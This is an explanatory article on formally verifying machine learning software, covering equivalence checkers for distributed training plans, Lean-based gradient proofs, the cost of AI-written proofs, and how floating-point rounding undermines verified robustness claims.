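Certigrad's fast version of backpropagation came with a proof that it always gives the same output as a slower, simpler one. Researchers have since proved theorems of the same form about software for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. If f is the simple program and g is the optimised or distributed one, the theorem is:

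$$\forall x:\quad g(x)=f(x)$$

Equivalence checking tries to prove that a complex program computes the same thing as a simple one. Developers don't have to write a separate specification, because the simple program serves as one. The method suits large models because developers usually write a model first as if it would run on one enormous GPU, then split the work among many real ones. The first version is short enough to compare with the published formulas, and most of the complications come from the split. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) counted 79 bugs specific to splitting the work in three training systems (Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler).

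### A missing sum

Multiplying the row [1 2] by the column (3, 4) gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. To split the work between two GPUs, a program can send 1 and 3 to one and 2 and 4 to the other. The GPUs compute 3 and 8, respectively. An operation called all-reduce then adds these results and gives both GPUs the total.

If the programmer forgets the all-reduce, the first GPU continues with 3 and the second with 8. Each value is still a single number, as the next step requires, so nothing crashes. Lu and colleagues point out that a missing all-reduce can look like the effect of a less precise number format.

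A numerical test can fail to detect a missing all-reduce. For the row [1 0.001], the correct answer is 3.004, which rounds to 3 in bf16. Without the all-reduce, the first GPU also has 3, so a tester who checked only that GPU would see no difference.

Comparing the programs algebraically, with symbols instead of numbers, avoids the problem. For the row [a₁ a₂] and the column (b₁, b₂), the simple program computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Without the all-reduce, the first GPU has only a₁b₁. The difference, a₂b₂, is nonzero when a₂ = b₂ = 1, so the programs are not equivalent. The symbols stand for real numbers, which never need rounding, so for a correct program the difference is exactly zero whatever the order of the additions, and the check needs no tolerance.

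The same algebra also reveals when an all-reduce sums over the wrong GPUs. Suppose a second pair of GPUs multiplies the row [5 6] from another training example by the same column. The two GPUs compute 15 and 24, which should sum to 39. If the all-reduce covers all four GPUs instead of each pair separately, every GPU gets 50. When the values are written as symbols, the result for one example contains terms from the other, which no correct program would produce.

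### Proving a whole training step

TrainVerify, the tool Lu and colleagues built, applies this algebra to a complete training step. It works on two graphs, in which each node is an operation and each arrow carries an array of numbers. One graph describes the model on a single GPU, and the other describes the execution plan, which sets out what every GPU computes and sends. Both include the forward pass, the backward pass, the weight update and measurements such as the size of the gradient.

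TrainVerify fills the arrays with symbols and compares the resulting formulas. If simplifying them doesn't show that they are equal, it passes them to Z3, an SMT solver, which looks for an input that makes the two graphs produce different outputs or proves that none exists. Unlike Lean, TrainVerify doesn't pass a finished proof to a small kernel for checking, so its users have to trust the solver.

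The formula for a whole model would be far too long, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages. It uses nnScaler's records of how the plan splits each array. For the product above, these records would show that the parts add up to the full result before the all-reduce, and that each GPU has a full copy afterwards. For each stage, TrainVerify assumes that the inputs match and proves that the outputs do. It can check many stages at once, even though each relies on the ones before it. The reasoning isn't circular, because the first stage relies only on the model's inputs, and TrainVerify accepts the plan only if every stage passes.

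### Why small arrays are enough

A single stage can still contain millions of numbers, so TrainVerify shrinks every array to the smallest size that keeps the structure of the calculation, often only a few entries across. In a matrix product, for example, the summed dimension must keep at least two entries, because with one there would be nothing to add.

Lu and colleagues prove that the result for small arrays carries over to the original sizes. Their argument relies on the repetitive structure of neural networks. Most operations compute every output entry with the same formula θ and change only which inputs go into it:

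$$y[i]=\theta\big(x[\tau_1(i)],\dots,x[\tau_k(i)]\big),\qquad \tau_j(i)=M_j\,i+b_j$$

Here i is the position of an output entry, and τ₁ to τₖ give the positions of the inputs it needs. If the two programs agree on one output entry for all possible inputs, their formulas must be equivalent. The proof must still show that the programs read the right inputs for every other entry. Each τ is a linear rule plus a constant, so its values at positions 0 and 1 along each dimension determine it.

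Suppose the correct program computes output i from input i, and a buggy one computes it from input 2i. They agree at position 0 but not at position 1, so the smallest array that exposes the bug has two outputs. The full proof also allows for programs that read the same inputs in a different order, since order does not affect a sum.

The proof uses induction for operations that combine an array into one number, such as a sum. If two such operations agree on arrays of two entries, they agree on arrays of any larger size, because the order and grouping of the entries don't affect the result.

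The theorem would not apply to a program that treated everything after the thousandth row differently, because that would break the assumption about τ. Some ordinary operations, such as looking up a token in a table or choosing the highest-scoring experts, don't fit the pattern either. Lu and colleagues wrote special code to handle these, so the guarantee depends on that code as well as on the theorem.

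### Results for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Lu and colleagues verified six plans on one 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory.

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 70B | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

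Nine hours is short compared with the weeks such a model takes to train. But nnScaler generated all six plans, so the proofs don't cover the software that Meta and DeepSeek used. For the largest DeepSeek model, the plan only approximates the official way of dividing the work. Some training programs also use deliberate shortcuts, such as limiting which machines' experts a token can use. TrainVerify lets users replace a shortcut with the exact calculation, and the proof then covers the program without the shortcut.

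Lu and colleagues tested TrainVerify by recreating 14 bugs from the three training systems, either in nnScaler's code or directly in its plans. TrainVerify rejected all 14 faulty plans, each within a minute. It rejected four before comparing formulas, two because of broken dependencies between operations and two because array sizes didn't match. It had to compare formulas to reject the other ten.

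Lu and colleagues describe a subtle bug in Megatron-LM. When the software split each text among several GPUs, it multiplied the loss by the number of GPUs to offset a later division by that number. A setting that averaged the loss over tokens changed the later step but left the multiplication in place. With two GPUs per text, the gradients were twice as large as they should have been. Adam largely cancels a constant factor like this, so the loss curve might have looked normal. Users and developers spent ten days finding the cause, and people had filed more than five other reports about the same code in the previous year. TrainVerify compares gradients algebraically, so the extra factor shows up as soon as it checks the final gradient of a single weight.

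TrainVerify also found three new kinds of faulty plan in nnScaler. In one, the plan divided a text among GPUs but didn't divide the table that gives each token's position, so each GPU numbered the tokens in its piece as if the piece were a separate text. The other two had not yet caused wrong results, but they revealed weaknesses in nnScaler that could do so later.

The proof covers only the plan, not the GPU kernels, the communication library or the code that manages memory while the plan runs. The DeepSpeed bug that lost most of each batch's gradients was in code that copied them to main memory, so a correct plan would probably not have prevented it.

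### Equality saturation and Scalify

TrainVerify gives every entry of its small arrays a separate symbol. Other tools treat each array as a single object and apply rewrite rules, which are general equations such as:

$$\begin{bmatrix}A_1 & A_2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}B_1\\ B_2\end{bmatrix}=A_1B_1+A_2B_2$$

This rule covers the product of [1 2] and (3, 4), and also the product of two matrices with thousands of rows and columns.

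Applying rewrite rules one at a time can lead to a dead end. Suppose a program simplifies (a × 2)/2. If it first rewrites a × 2 as a + a, it can no longer use the rule that multiplying and dividing by 2 cancel out. Equality saturation avoids this by keeping every form of an expression in an e-graph, a data structure that groups together forms known to be equal. Each rule adds new forms or merges two groups, and the process continues until no rule changes the e-graph. When two groups merge, so do any larger expressions that differ only in which of the two they contain. If the outputs of two programs end up in the same group, the programs are equivalent.

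*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that combines equality saturation with labels that record how the GPUs share each array. Scalify labels an array "sharded" if each GPU has a different piece, and "partial" if the GPUs' values still need adding together. Multiplying [1 2] by (3, 4) on two GPUs gives a partial result, and an all-reduce removes the label. If the all-reduce is missing, the next operation receives a partial array where the simple program has a complete one. No rule covers that case, so Scalify reports the line of code where the proof failed. That line is in the right function, but the report does not identify the missing operation.

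Scalify also tracks how programs rearrange arrays, which shape checks can't do. Transposing an array with rows [1 2 3] and [4 5 6] gives the rows [1 4], [2 5] and [3 6], while reading its numbers in order into the new shape gives [1 2], [3 4] and [5 6]. Both results have three rows and two columns, so a program that confuses them will keep running. Amazon's software for running language models on its own chips had a bug like this that mixed up the order of texts and tokens after the attention layer. Scalify names each dimension and follows the names through every rearrangement to check that they end up in the same order.

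Because each label applies to a whole array, Scalify's running time doesn't depend on the size of the arrays or the number of processors. Scalify also reuses its results when a model repeats the same layer. It verified Llama-3.1-405B in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Zulkifli and colleagues say that TrainVerify takes days for this model, but the final version of TrainVerify took eight hours. The tasks also differed, as Scalify checked only inference on 32 processor cores, while TrainVerify checked a full training step on 8,192 GPUs.

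Scalify detected 17 of 19 bugs that Zulkifli and colleagues recreated from several systems. Four of them were missing all-reduces, including one from Megatron-LM's backward pass for layers with frozen weights. The two bugs it missed arose outside the stage at which Amazon's software builds the graph. Scalify also found five new bugs in Amazon's software.

### Entangle: rebuilding the simple program's output

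A distributed program often leaves its output in pieces, so a checker needs to know how the pieces fit together. In *It Takes Two to Entangle*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ask whether the simple program's output can be rebuilt from the pieces by only rearranging and adding them, a property they call model refinement. Without this restriction, a program that only returned its inputs would pass, because the rebuilding step could do the whole calculation.

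Their tool, Entangle, takes one operation of the simple program at a time. For the matrix product, it works as follows:

1. It replaces the inputs with their pieces, so the product of A and B becomes the product of [A₁ A₂] and (B₁, B₂).
2. It applies the rule above and gets A₁B₁ + A₂B₂.
3. It finds that the distributed program computes C₁ = A₁B₁ and C₂ = A₂B₂, so the product equals C₁ + C₂.
4. It keeps this formula because it only adds pieces together, and uses it for the next operation.

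If the program ends there without an all-reduce, refinement still holds, because adding 3 and 8 gives the correct total, 11. Users who expect each GPU to have the total have to specify this for Entangle to check it. If the next operation squares the result, the missing all-reduce is an error whether or not they specified it. The correct answer is 121, but the GPUs have 9 and 64, and no way of rearranging or adding those values gives the right result for every input. Entangle would report a failure at the squaring operation.

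Wang and colleagues developed the tool after programmers at ByteDance introduced several bugs while distributing a new model. One bug affected a penalty that keeps a model from sending too many tokens to the same expert. The program added up the penalty across GPUs without first dividing it by the number of GPUs, so on eight GPUs the penalty would have been eight times too large. In another, the program divided both the tokens and the expert weights between GPUs, when each GPU needed all the weights. With two GPUs, it computed X₁A₁ and X₂A₂ but never X₁A₂ or X₂A₁. The arrays had the expected sizes, so a shape check would have missed this bug.

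Entangle took between 10 and 245 seconds to check models including GPT, Qwen2 and Llama-3. For most of them, it checked only the forward pass because the tools for extracting graphs didn't capture enough of the backward pass.

Both Scalify and Entangle can reject a correct program. Entangle, for example, may reject one that performs its operations in a different order from the reference model or uses different optimised GPU kernels. Entangle raised no false alarms on the models Wang and colleagues tried, but a developer still has to look at the code before concluding that a rejected program has a bug.

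### Emerge: two libraries, one model

The Transformers library from Hugging Face and the faster serving program vLLM contain separately written versions of the same models. The graphs of two versions can differ so much that writing rules by hand would be impractical. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that proposes the rules automatically. Emerge runs both programs on the same input and looks for intermediate arrays whose values match, allowing for small numerical differences. It then works out a general rule that would explain the match and tries to confirm that rule.

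Emerge proves some rules with an SMT solver and tests others on random inputs. In GPT-2, one library cuts an array into pieces of width 512, while the other cuts it into three equal parts. The two operations are equivalent only if the array is 1,536 wide, and the solver can prove that rule. For attention, however, vLLM uses a single GPU kernel whose inner workings don't appear in the graph. Emerge tests rules involving such kernels on inputs of suitable sizes and labels them "empirically validated" instead of "formally verified".

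The rule that relates the two libraries' linear layers in GPT-2 is also supported only by random tests. Emerge can match the models' final outputs only by first matching the layers that lead to them, so its overall result for GPT-2 is not a proof for all inputs.

Emerge is still a useful bug finder. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and identified the exact faulty operation in six of them. TTrace, which compares the numbers inside two programs, detected seven of the 13. Emerge also found eight new problems, all of which developers confirmed. In several of them, the software ignored one of the model's settings. For example, vLLM lacked the adjustment that an early Qwen model makes to its attention for long texts. Proving that correct versions were equivalent took between 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 and 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters.

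### Using a proof to narrow down the cause

Proving equivalence is useful even when it uncovers no bugs. Zulkifli and colleagues argue that if a verified model still performs badly, developers can stop looking for software bugs and consider numerical errors or faulty hardware. The model's design is another possible cause, since an implementation that matches a poorly designed reference model will also perform badly.

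If a model has a higher loss on 64 GPUs than on one, a developer without a proof has to estimate how much of the gap rounding could explain, as TTrace and Plumbline do. A proof that the two graphs are equivalent rules out a missing sum or a wrongly divided array, whatever the size of the gap. The developer can then look for another cause by repeating the run in a more precise format or on different machines.

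Zulkifli and colleagues' claim is too broad if "software bugs" includes bugs outside the graph. They acknowledge elsewhere that Scalify can't detect errors in the timing of operations or errors that occur before the software builds the graph. Many bugs are outside the graph, including most of the silent problems Wen and colleagues found at Amazon.

### What the proofs assume

The reference has to be right, because a proof of equivalence misses any mistake that the two programs share, as does a test that compares them. Emerge found one of its problems in Transformers, which many developers treat as the reference. With certain attention software, Transformers ignored a GPT-2 setting that controls how the model scales its attention. TrainVerify could also miss a mistake in its reference, because nnScaler produces both of its graphs. An error in how nnScaler reads the model's code could appear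 in both graphs and go undetected.

The rules also have to be correct. Suppose someone added a rule that dividing a list by its total gives the same result when a program handles each half separately. For the list [1 3], dividing the whole list gives [0.25 0.75], but dividing each half separately gives [1 1]. With that rule, an e-graph would put unequal expressions in the same group, and the mistake would spread to everything that depends on them. People wrote most of the rules by hand. Entangle has about 4,100 lines of code for stating and checking its rules. Scalify has 25 general rules, which take up about 6,500 lines together with support for the operations they cover. TrainVerify instead needs a symbolic version of each operation, and its developers wrote 40 of these in 32 hours.

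Finally, the graph has to match the program that runs. Two of the three bugs that Emerge missed were in branches of the code that its test inputs never reached, so they weren't in the graph. The third was in how the weights were loaded. In nnScaler, the code that measures the size of the gradient across GPUs is also outside the graph, so Lu and colleagues added their own version of it. If the original code contained a mistake that their version didn't, the proof would succeed but the training run would still be wrong.

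## Later proof-assistant systems and the cost of writing proofs

Equivalence checkers extract a graph from existing code, and the graph can differ from the program that runs. Other researchers have followed Certigrad and written the machine learning code inside a proof assistant, so that the theorem and the program share one definition. Their systems cover many more layer types than Certigrad, but the proofs still do not cover the fast GPU code.

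### Random programs: two guarantees without a proof assistant

Two projects after Certigrad studied the gradients of programs that make random choices, but neither gave a machine-checked proof about running code. In *Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2019), Lee, Yu and colleagues examined variational inference, which approximates a difficult posterior with a simpler distribution called the guide. They identified the conditions the score-function gradient needs and wrote a tool that automatically checks one of them, that the model and the guide can produce the same values.

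If the model allows a standard deviation only between 0 and 10 but the guide draws it from a normal distribution, the guide will eventually draw a negative number. The model gives that number a probability of zero, so the objective contains the logarithm of zero. Lee and colleagues ran their tool on eight examples from the website of Pyro, a library for such models. The tool found a bug in one example and an unusual use of the inference method in another, and the other six passed.

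*ADEV* (Lew, Huot and colleagues, 2023) turns one random program into another whose average output is the derivative of the original's average output. Suppose a program tosses a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and the loss is 0 for heads and −θ/2 for tails. The expected loss is (θ² − θ)/2, which is lowest at θ = ½. Differentiating each run separately gives 0 for heads and −½ for tails, an average of −(1 − θ)/2. This is negative for every θ below 1, so training would push θ to 1. ADEV also accounts for θ's effect on the coin, so its estimates average θ − ½, the true gradient.

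Lew and colleagues proved their method correct on paper, for a small mathematical language, and wrote a prototype in a few dozen lines of Haskell. The proof doesn't cover the prototype's code, so it can't rule out a typing error there. The tool for Pyro has a similar gap, because its own code could contain a bug. In Certigrad, Lean's kernel checks a theorem about the program that runs, although the theorem treats the program's numbers as exact.

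### TorchLean: shapes that the compiler checks

Developers who want to prove something about a network usually write it in PyTorch, export it to another format and analyse the exported copy. If the conversion introduces a mistake, they prove a fact about one network and run another. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a library meant to prevent this mismatch. Users define and train networks in Lean 4, the current version of Lean, with commands much like PyTorch's. Training, gradients and proofs all refer to the same computation graph.

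In PyTorch, an array's shape is known only when the program runs. In TorchLean, the shape is part of the array's type, which the compiler uses to check what a program may do with the array, so a program that combines arrays of incompatible shapes doesn't compile. This should catch some silent bugs as well as those that cause crashes, because shape mistakes don't always raise an error.

One common mistake involves broadcasting, which stretches a small array to match a larger one. Suppose a network gives one example the scores [1 2] and another the scores [3 4], and the program should add 10 to each example's first score and 20 to its second. The correct result is [11 22] and [13 24]. If the program stretches the pair (10, 20) in the wrong direction, it adds 10 to both of the first example's scores and 20 to both of the second's, giving [11 12] and [23 24]. PyTorch raises no error because the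 result has the expected shape.

In TorchLean, the programmer has to write each array stretch (broadcast) explicitly. If the code is written for any number of examples and any number of classes, the compiler treats those numbers as two different sizes and rejects a stretch in the wrong direction. But the software that swapped the rows and columns of square matrices in gpt-oss-20b would still have compiled, because the swap doesn't change a square matrix's shape.

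### One graph, several kinds of number

TorchLean's graph fixes which operations to perform but not what kind of number to perform them on. Users can choose among several:

| Kind of number | Use |
|---|---|
| Real numbers | Theorems about gradients |
| Real numbers, rounded after each operation | Theorems about rounding error |
| A bit-by-bit model of fp32 written in Lean | Runs with precisely defined rounding |
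| Intervals and affine bounds | Limits on the output for a whole range of inputs |
| The computer's own fp32 | Fast runs, with unproved arithmetic |

Interval arithmetic is simple but can give loose bounds. If x is between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two x's as unrelated. Affine bounds keep track of the fact that both are the same x and give exactly 0.

The model of fp32 is necessary because Lean's kernel has no access to the inner workings of Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, so nobody can prove anything about their rounding without extra assumptions. George and colleagues proved that the basic operations of their model return the correctly rounded real-number answer as long as nothing overflows. These proofs don't show that a particular chip behaves like the model.

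In a small test that refined a neural controller by searching for inputs where it might fail, PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean's fp32 model took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. The model is too slow for training a large network, but a developer could use it to check a few suspicious operations.

### The backpropagation theorem

TorchLean's main theorem about gradients is:

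$$\text{backprop}(G,x,s)=\big(D[\![G]\!](x)\big)^{\top}s$$

Here G is the graph, x is its input and ⟦G⟧ is the function that G computes. D⟦G⟧(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and its transpose, marked by ⊤, is the adjoint derivative. The vector s gives each output a weight. If the only output is the loss and its weight is 1, the right side is the ordinary gradient.

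Suppose a graph has inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 and computes two outputs, x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂, with weights 1 and 10. The derivatives of the outputs with respect to x₁ are 3 and 1, so backpropagation should return 3 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 13 for x₁. It should return 2 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 12 for x₂. Because x₁ affects both outputs, the program has to add the contributions 3 and 10. A program that replaced one contribution with the other would return 3 or 10 for x₁, which would violate the theorem.

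The theorem holds for every graph whose shapes fit together, provided that each operation has a correct derivative rule. George and colleagues proved the theorem once, so a developer who adds a new operation only has to prove that operation's rule correct. For functions with a corner, such as ReLU, which has one at zero, they proved a weaker version that applies at individual points under stated conditions.

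This theorem is narrower than Certigrad's in one respect. It covers only graphs without random draws, so it doesn't establish that a gradient is correct on average when the model samples some of its values. A developer training a variational autoencoder would need an additional proof for that.

### Boundary bugs and unproved GPU code

George and colleagues also collected small examples of bugs that arise where components meet. One is the broadcasting mistake. Another is a faulty mask in a language model, or old entries left in its memory of earlier tokens, which lets later words influence a prediction that should depend only on earlier ones. If this happens in training, the model can partly copy the answer, and its loss will look better than it should.

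George and colleagues' numerical example is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is part of the cross-entropy loss. With scores of 100 and 0, the obvious program computes e¹⁰⁰, about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which overflows to infinity because the largest fp32 number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A stable program subtracts the largest score first and adds it back at the end, so no exponential exceeds 1. The two formulas are equal for real numbers, so a proof about real numbers would hold for either program. The difference appears in the fp32 model. George and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't indicate what share of real bugs TorchLean would catch.

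For speed, TorchLean can pass work to GPU kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips. Lean's proof checker doesn't check these kernels or the Nvidia libraries they call. TorchLean records what each GPU kernel is supposed to compute, and developers either test that the kernel does so or list this as an assumption. George and colleagues use equality theorems to relate FlashAttention's block-by-block method for computing attention to the standard formula, but they don't prove that the GPU kernel follows that method correctly. This omission matters because GPU kernels are a common source of silent errors.

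### Layer proofs with no added axioms

Koonce, in *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, takes a different route to the GPU. The project contains 48 theorems about backward passes, which cover individual layers, other operations and complete networks. For a layer that computes f, each theorem has the form:

$$\text{backward}(x,dy)_i=\sum_j \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}(x)\;dy_j$$

The vector dy holds the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs, and the left side is the value the layer passes back to its i-th input. TorchLean uses the same adjoint derivative. Koonce proved the formula for dense layers, convolutions, normalisation and attention, among others, then used the chain rule to combine the results into theorems about whole networks.

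The proofs rest on Lean's three standard axioms and no others:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- If a collection is not empty, a proof may pick a member of it.
- When a proof groups things that count as equivalent, members of the same group become equal.

Certigrad assumed standard facts about gradients and integrals as axioms. Early drafts of Koonce's project also added axioms, but Koonce later replaced them with proofs from Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of mathematics. A separate program rechecks 49 of the project's theorems with Lean's kernel and fails if any of them depends on an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

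Three of the theorems can't expose a mistake because they are true by definition. They cover ReLU, max-pooling and a simple network with ReLU layers, and for each of these Koonce defined the backward pass as Mathlib's derivative. ReLU has no derivative at zero, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, has none when two are tied for largest. Mathlib assigns a derivative of zero at such points, while the code that runs follows the usual conventions. The informative results are separate theorems that apply away from these points.

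To connect the proofs to a GPU, Koonce represents each backward pass as a data structure in Lean and proves that its meaning equals the derivative already proved correct. A small program prints that structure as code for the IREE compiler. For two image models, the printed code covers a whole training step, including the weight update. The proofs do not cover the printing program or IREE, so Koonce tests them by training the same network through a separate system based on Google's JAX library. For a small network on handwritten digits, the losses at the first step differed by about 0.0000002.

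Koonce also proved limits on rounding error for a three-layer digit classifier, assuming each operation's relative error is at most 2⁻²⁴. The limits hold for any order of addition, which matters because compilers rearrange sums. The rounding errors measured in a real training run were far below these limits.

| Quantity | Proved limit on the error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Output scores | 5,100 | 0.000016 |
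| Derivative of the loss with respect to the scores | 0.021 | 0.0000022 |
| Last layer's weights after one update | 1.25 | 0.0000000075 |

The largest weight in the trained network was 0.52, so a limit of 1.25 permits an error more than twice as large as any weight. A developer could not use this limit to tell whether a discrepancy came from rounding or a bug. The limits are loose because they are calculated for the worst case at every operation. Koonce concludes that deeper networks will need limits calculated for each run.

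### What proofs cost when people write them

The usual benchmarks for proof effort come from ordinary software. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 435 lines of code per person-year, or about two per working day. At the same rate, a million-line library would take about 2,300 person-years.

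Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. CompCert took six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Selsam and colleagues reported that proofs substantially increased the work on Certigrad, but gave no comparable figure. Changes to code can also break proofs, which someone then has to repair.

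Automation reduces the work of writing proofs. Dafny is a programming language that passes most proof steps to an SMT solver, the kind of tool that TrainVerify uses. When the solver gets stuck, programmers still have to supply hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats, and few have the training to write them. TrainVerify needed even less manual work, because it handles only one kind of theorem about one kind of program.

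### Proofs written by AI

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, reported proofs on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that a typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

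The specifications came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, each of which passes generated data to one entry point and checks for a crash. Claude turned each test into a statement about every possible input below a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

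The work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, reports that one bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Random testing would be very unlikely to trigger it. Claude also fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

These safety properties of ordinary software don't establish that training code is correct. A program that computes the wrong gradient and exits normally meets a no-crash specification. Such proofs would therefore rule out many of the crashes in the bug surveys but few of the silent bugs, apart from those caused by reading or writing the wrong memory. In one case, Anthropic's team went further and proved that the zlib decompression code in Linux follows its published standard, which they could do because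 the standard already existed.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI agents had verified the main cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*). The agents proved properties of what the program computes, not only that it doesn't crash. They wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million about the compiled code. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the work took four weeks and human experts reviewed every specification. When the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, the system proved both versions insecure.

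The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). Libnanews' *Signal* reports that it also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, which people have to check for themselves. Those lines equal only 0.4% of the proof's length, but three times the length of seL4's entire C code.

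### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI will make formal verification mainstream. Language models make mistakes, but a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again, so mistakes only waste computing time. Kleppmann also expects demand to rise, because people will have more AI-written code than they can review. In The New York Times, Metz quotes Clark Barrett, a co-founder of a company in this field, who believes the methods behind AI's recent mathematical proofs will work for software too.

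The results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind support the part of this argument about writing proofs. They are weaker evidence that verification will become routine, because both teams included specialists and chose properties they knew how to state. Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to reduce the effort required, which suggests that the effort still matters.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree that proofs are getting easier to produce, and argue that the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model of the program. They describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't show that the code is correct, because the AI also chose what to prove.

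Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people can check a bug report far more easily than the definitions behind a large proof. Keles is optimistic about AI-written proofs but wants developers to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much a specification helps in finding bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude searched for 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, given either the source code alone or the source code and the rule it was supposed to obey. When Claude tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct, it found eight bugs without the rules and all 21 with them. When it only reviewed the code, it found 11 without the rules and 20 with them.

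No proof assistant checked these informal proofs. The code was also known to break each rule, so the rules gave Claude a strong hint about where to look. Rules written before anyone has found a bug would probably help less. Even so, Claude could reason well about a rule that it often failed to work out for itself.

Some specifications for machine learning code are easy to write. A gradient has to equal the derivative of the loss, and a distributed program has to match its single-GPU version. Making proofs easier to write should help most in these cases, especially because developers can reuse the layer theorems in TorchLean and in Koonce's project. It is harder to specify which tokens should count towards the loss, or which reward a model should be trained to maximize, because these depend on intentions that developers may never have written down.

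GPU kernels are hard to verify because the machine is hard to describe. The formula for a matrix product is short, but a proof about the compiled code would need a precise model of the chip's instructions and of thousands of concurrent threads, plus a bound on rounding error tight enough to be useful. Anthropic's proofs cover only single-threaded programs.

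## What a proof does not cover

A program with a valid proof can still give wrong results if part of the trusted base is wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three verified systems that coordinate groups of servers. They found 16 bugs, most of them where proved code met unproved code, such as the operating system. The rest were in the specifications and the verification tools, and none were in the protocols that the proofs covered.

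### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Selsam and colleagues concede that running Certigrad with floating-point numbers technically invalidates its theorem. They argue that rounding errors are well understood, could in principle be ruled out by further proofs, and differ in kind from the mathematical mistakes Certigrad is meant to remove. This argument is mostly fair for developers checking their own gradient code, because a reversed sign is wrong in any number format. It fails for robustness proofs, which are about trained networks.

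Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked proofs by MIPVerify. This program either claims that no change to an image below a certain size will alter a network's answer, or finds a change that does. The attack had three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just classes it as safe.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to a different answer.
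3. Make tiny random changes to the pixels, of up to 0.0000002 at a time on a scale from 0 to 1, until rounding error tips the network over.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two collections, with five ways of running the same network on CPUs and GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify had wrongly ruled out. One fast but less precise way of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82.

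Few ordinary images are so close to the limit. Jia and Rinard reject the safety margin gained by proving robustness against slightly larger changes than necessary, because nobody has shown how large that margin must be. Someone who designs a malicious network can also amplify rounding errors, for example by multiplying an output by ten million.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built such networks. One of their tricks uses this sum:

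$$2^{24}+1-2^{24}$$

The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is exactly 1, but fp32 gives 0 because it has no number between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴. Szász and colleagues added this sum to a network that classifies handwritten digits and made the network answer wrongly whenever the result was 0. The network's accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in fp32. A verifier that used 64-bit arithmetic therefore analysed a network that behaved well.

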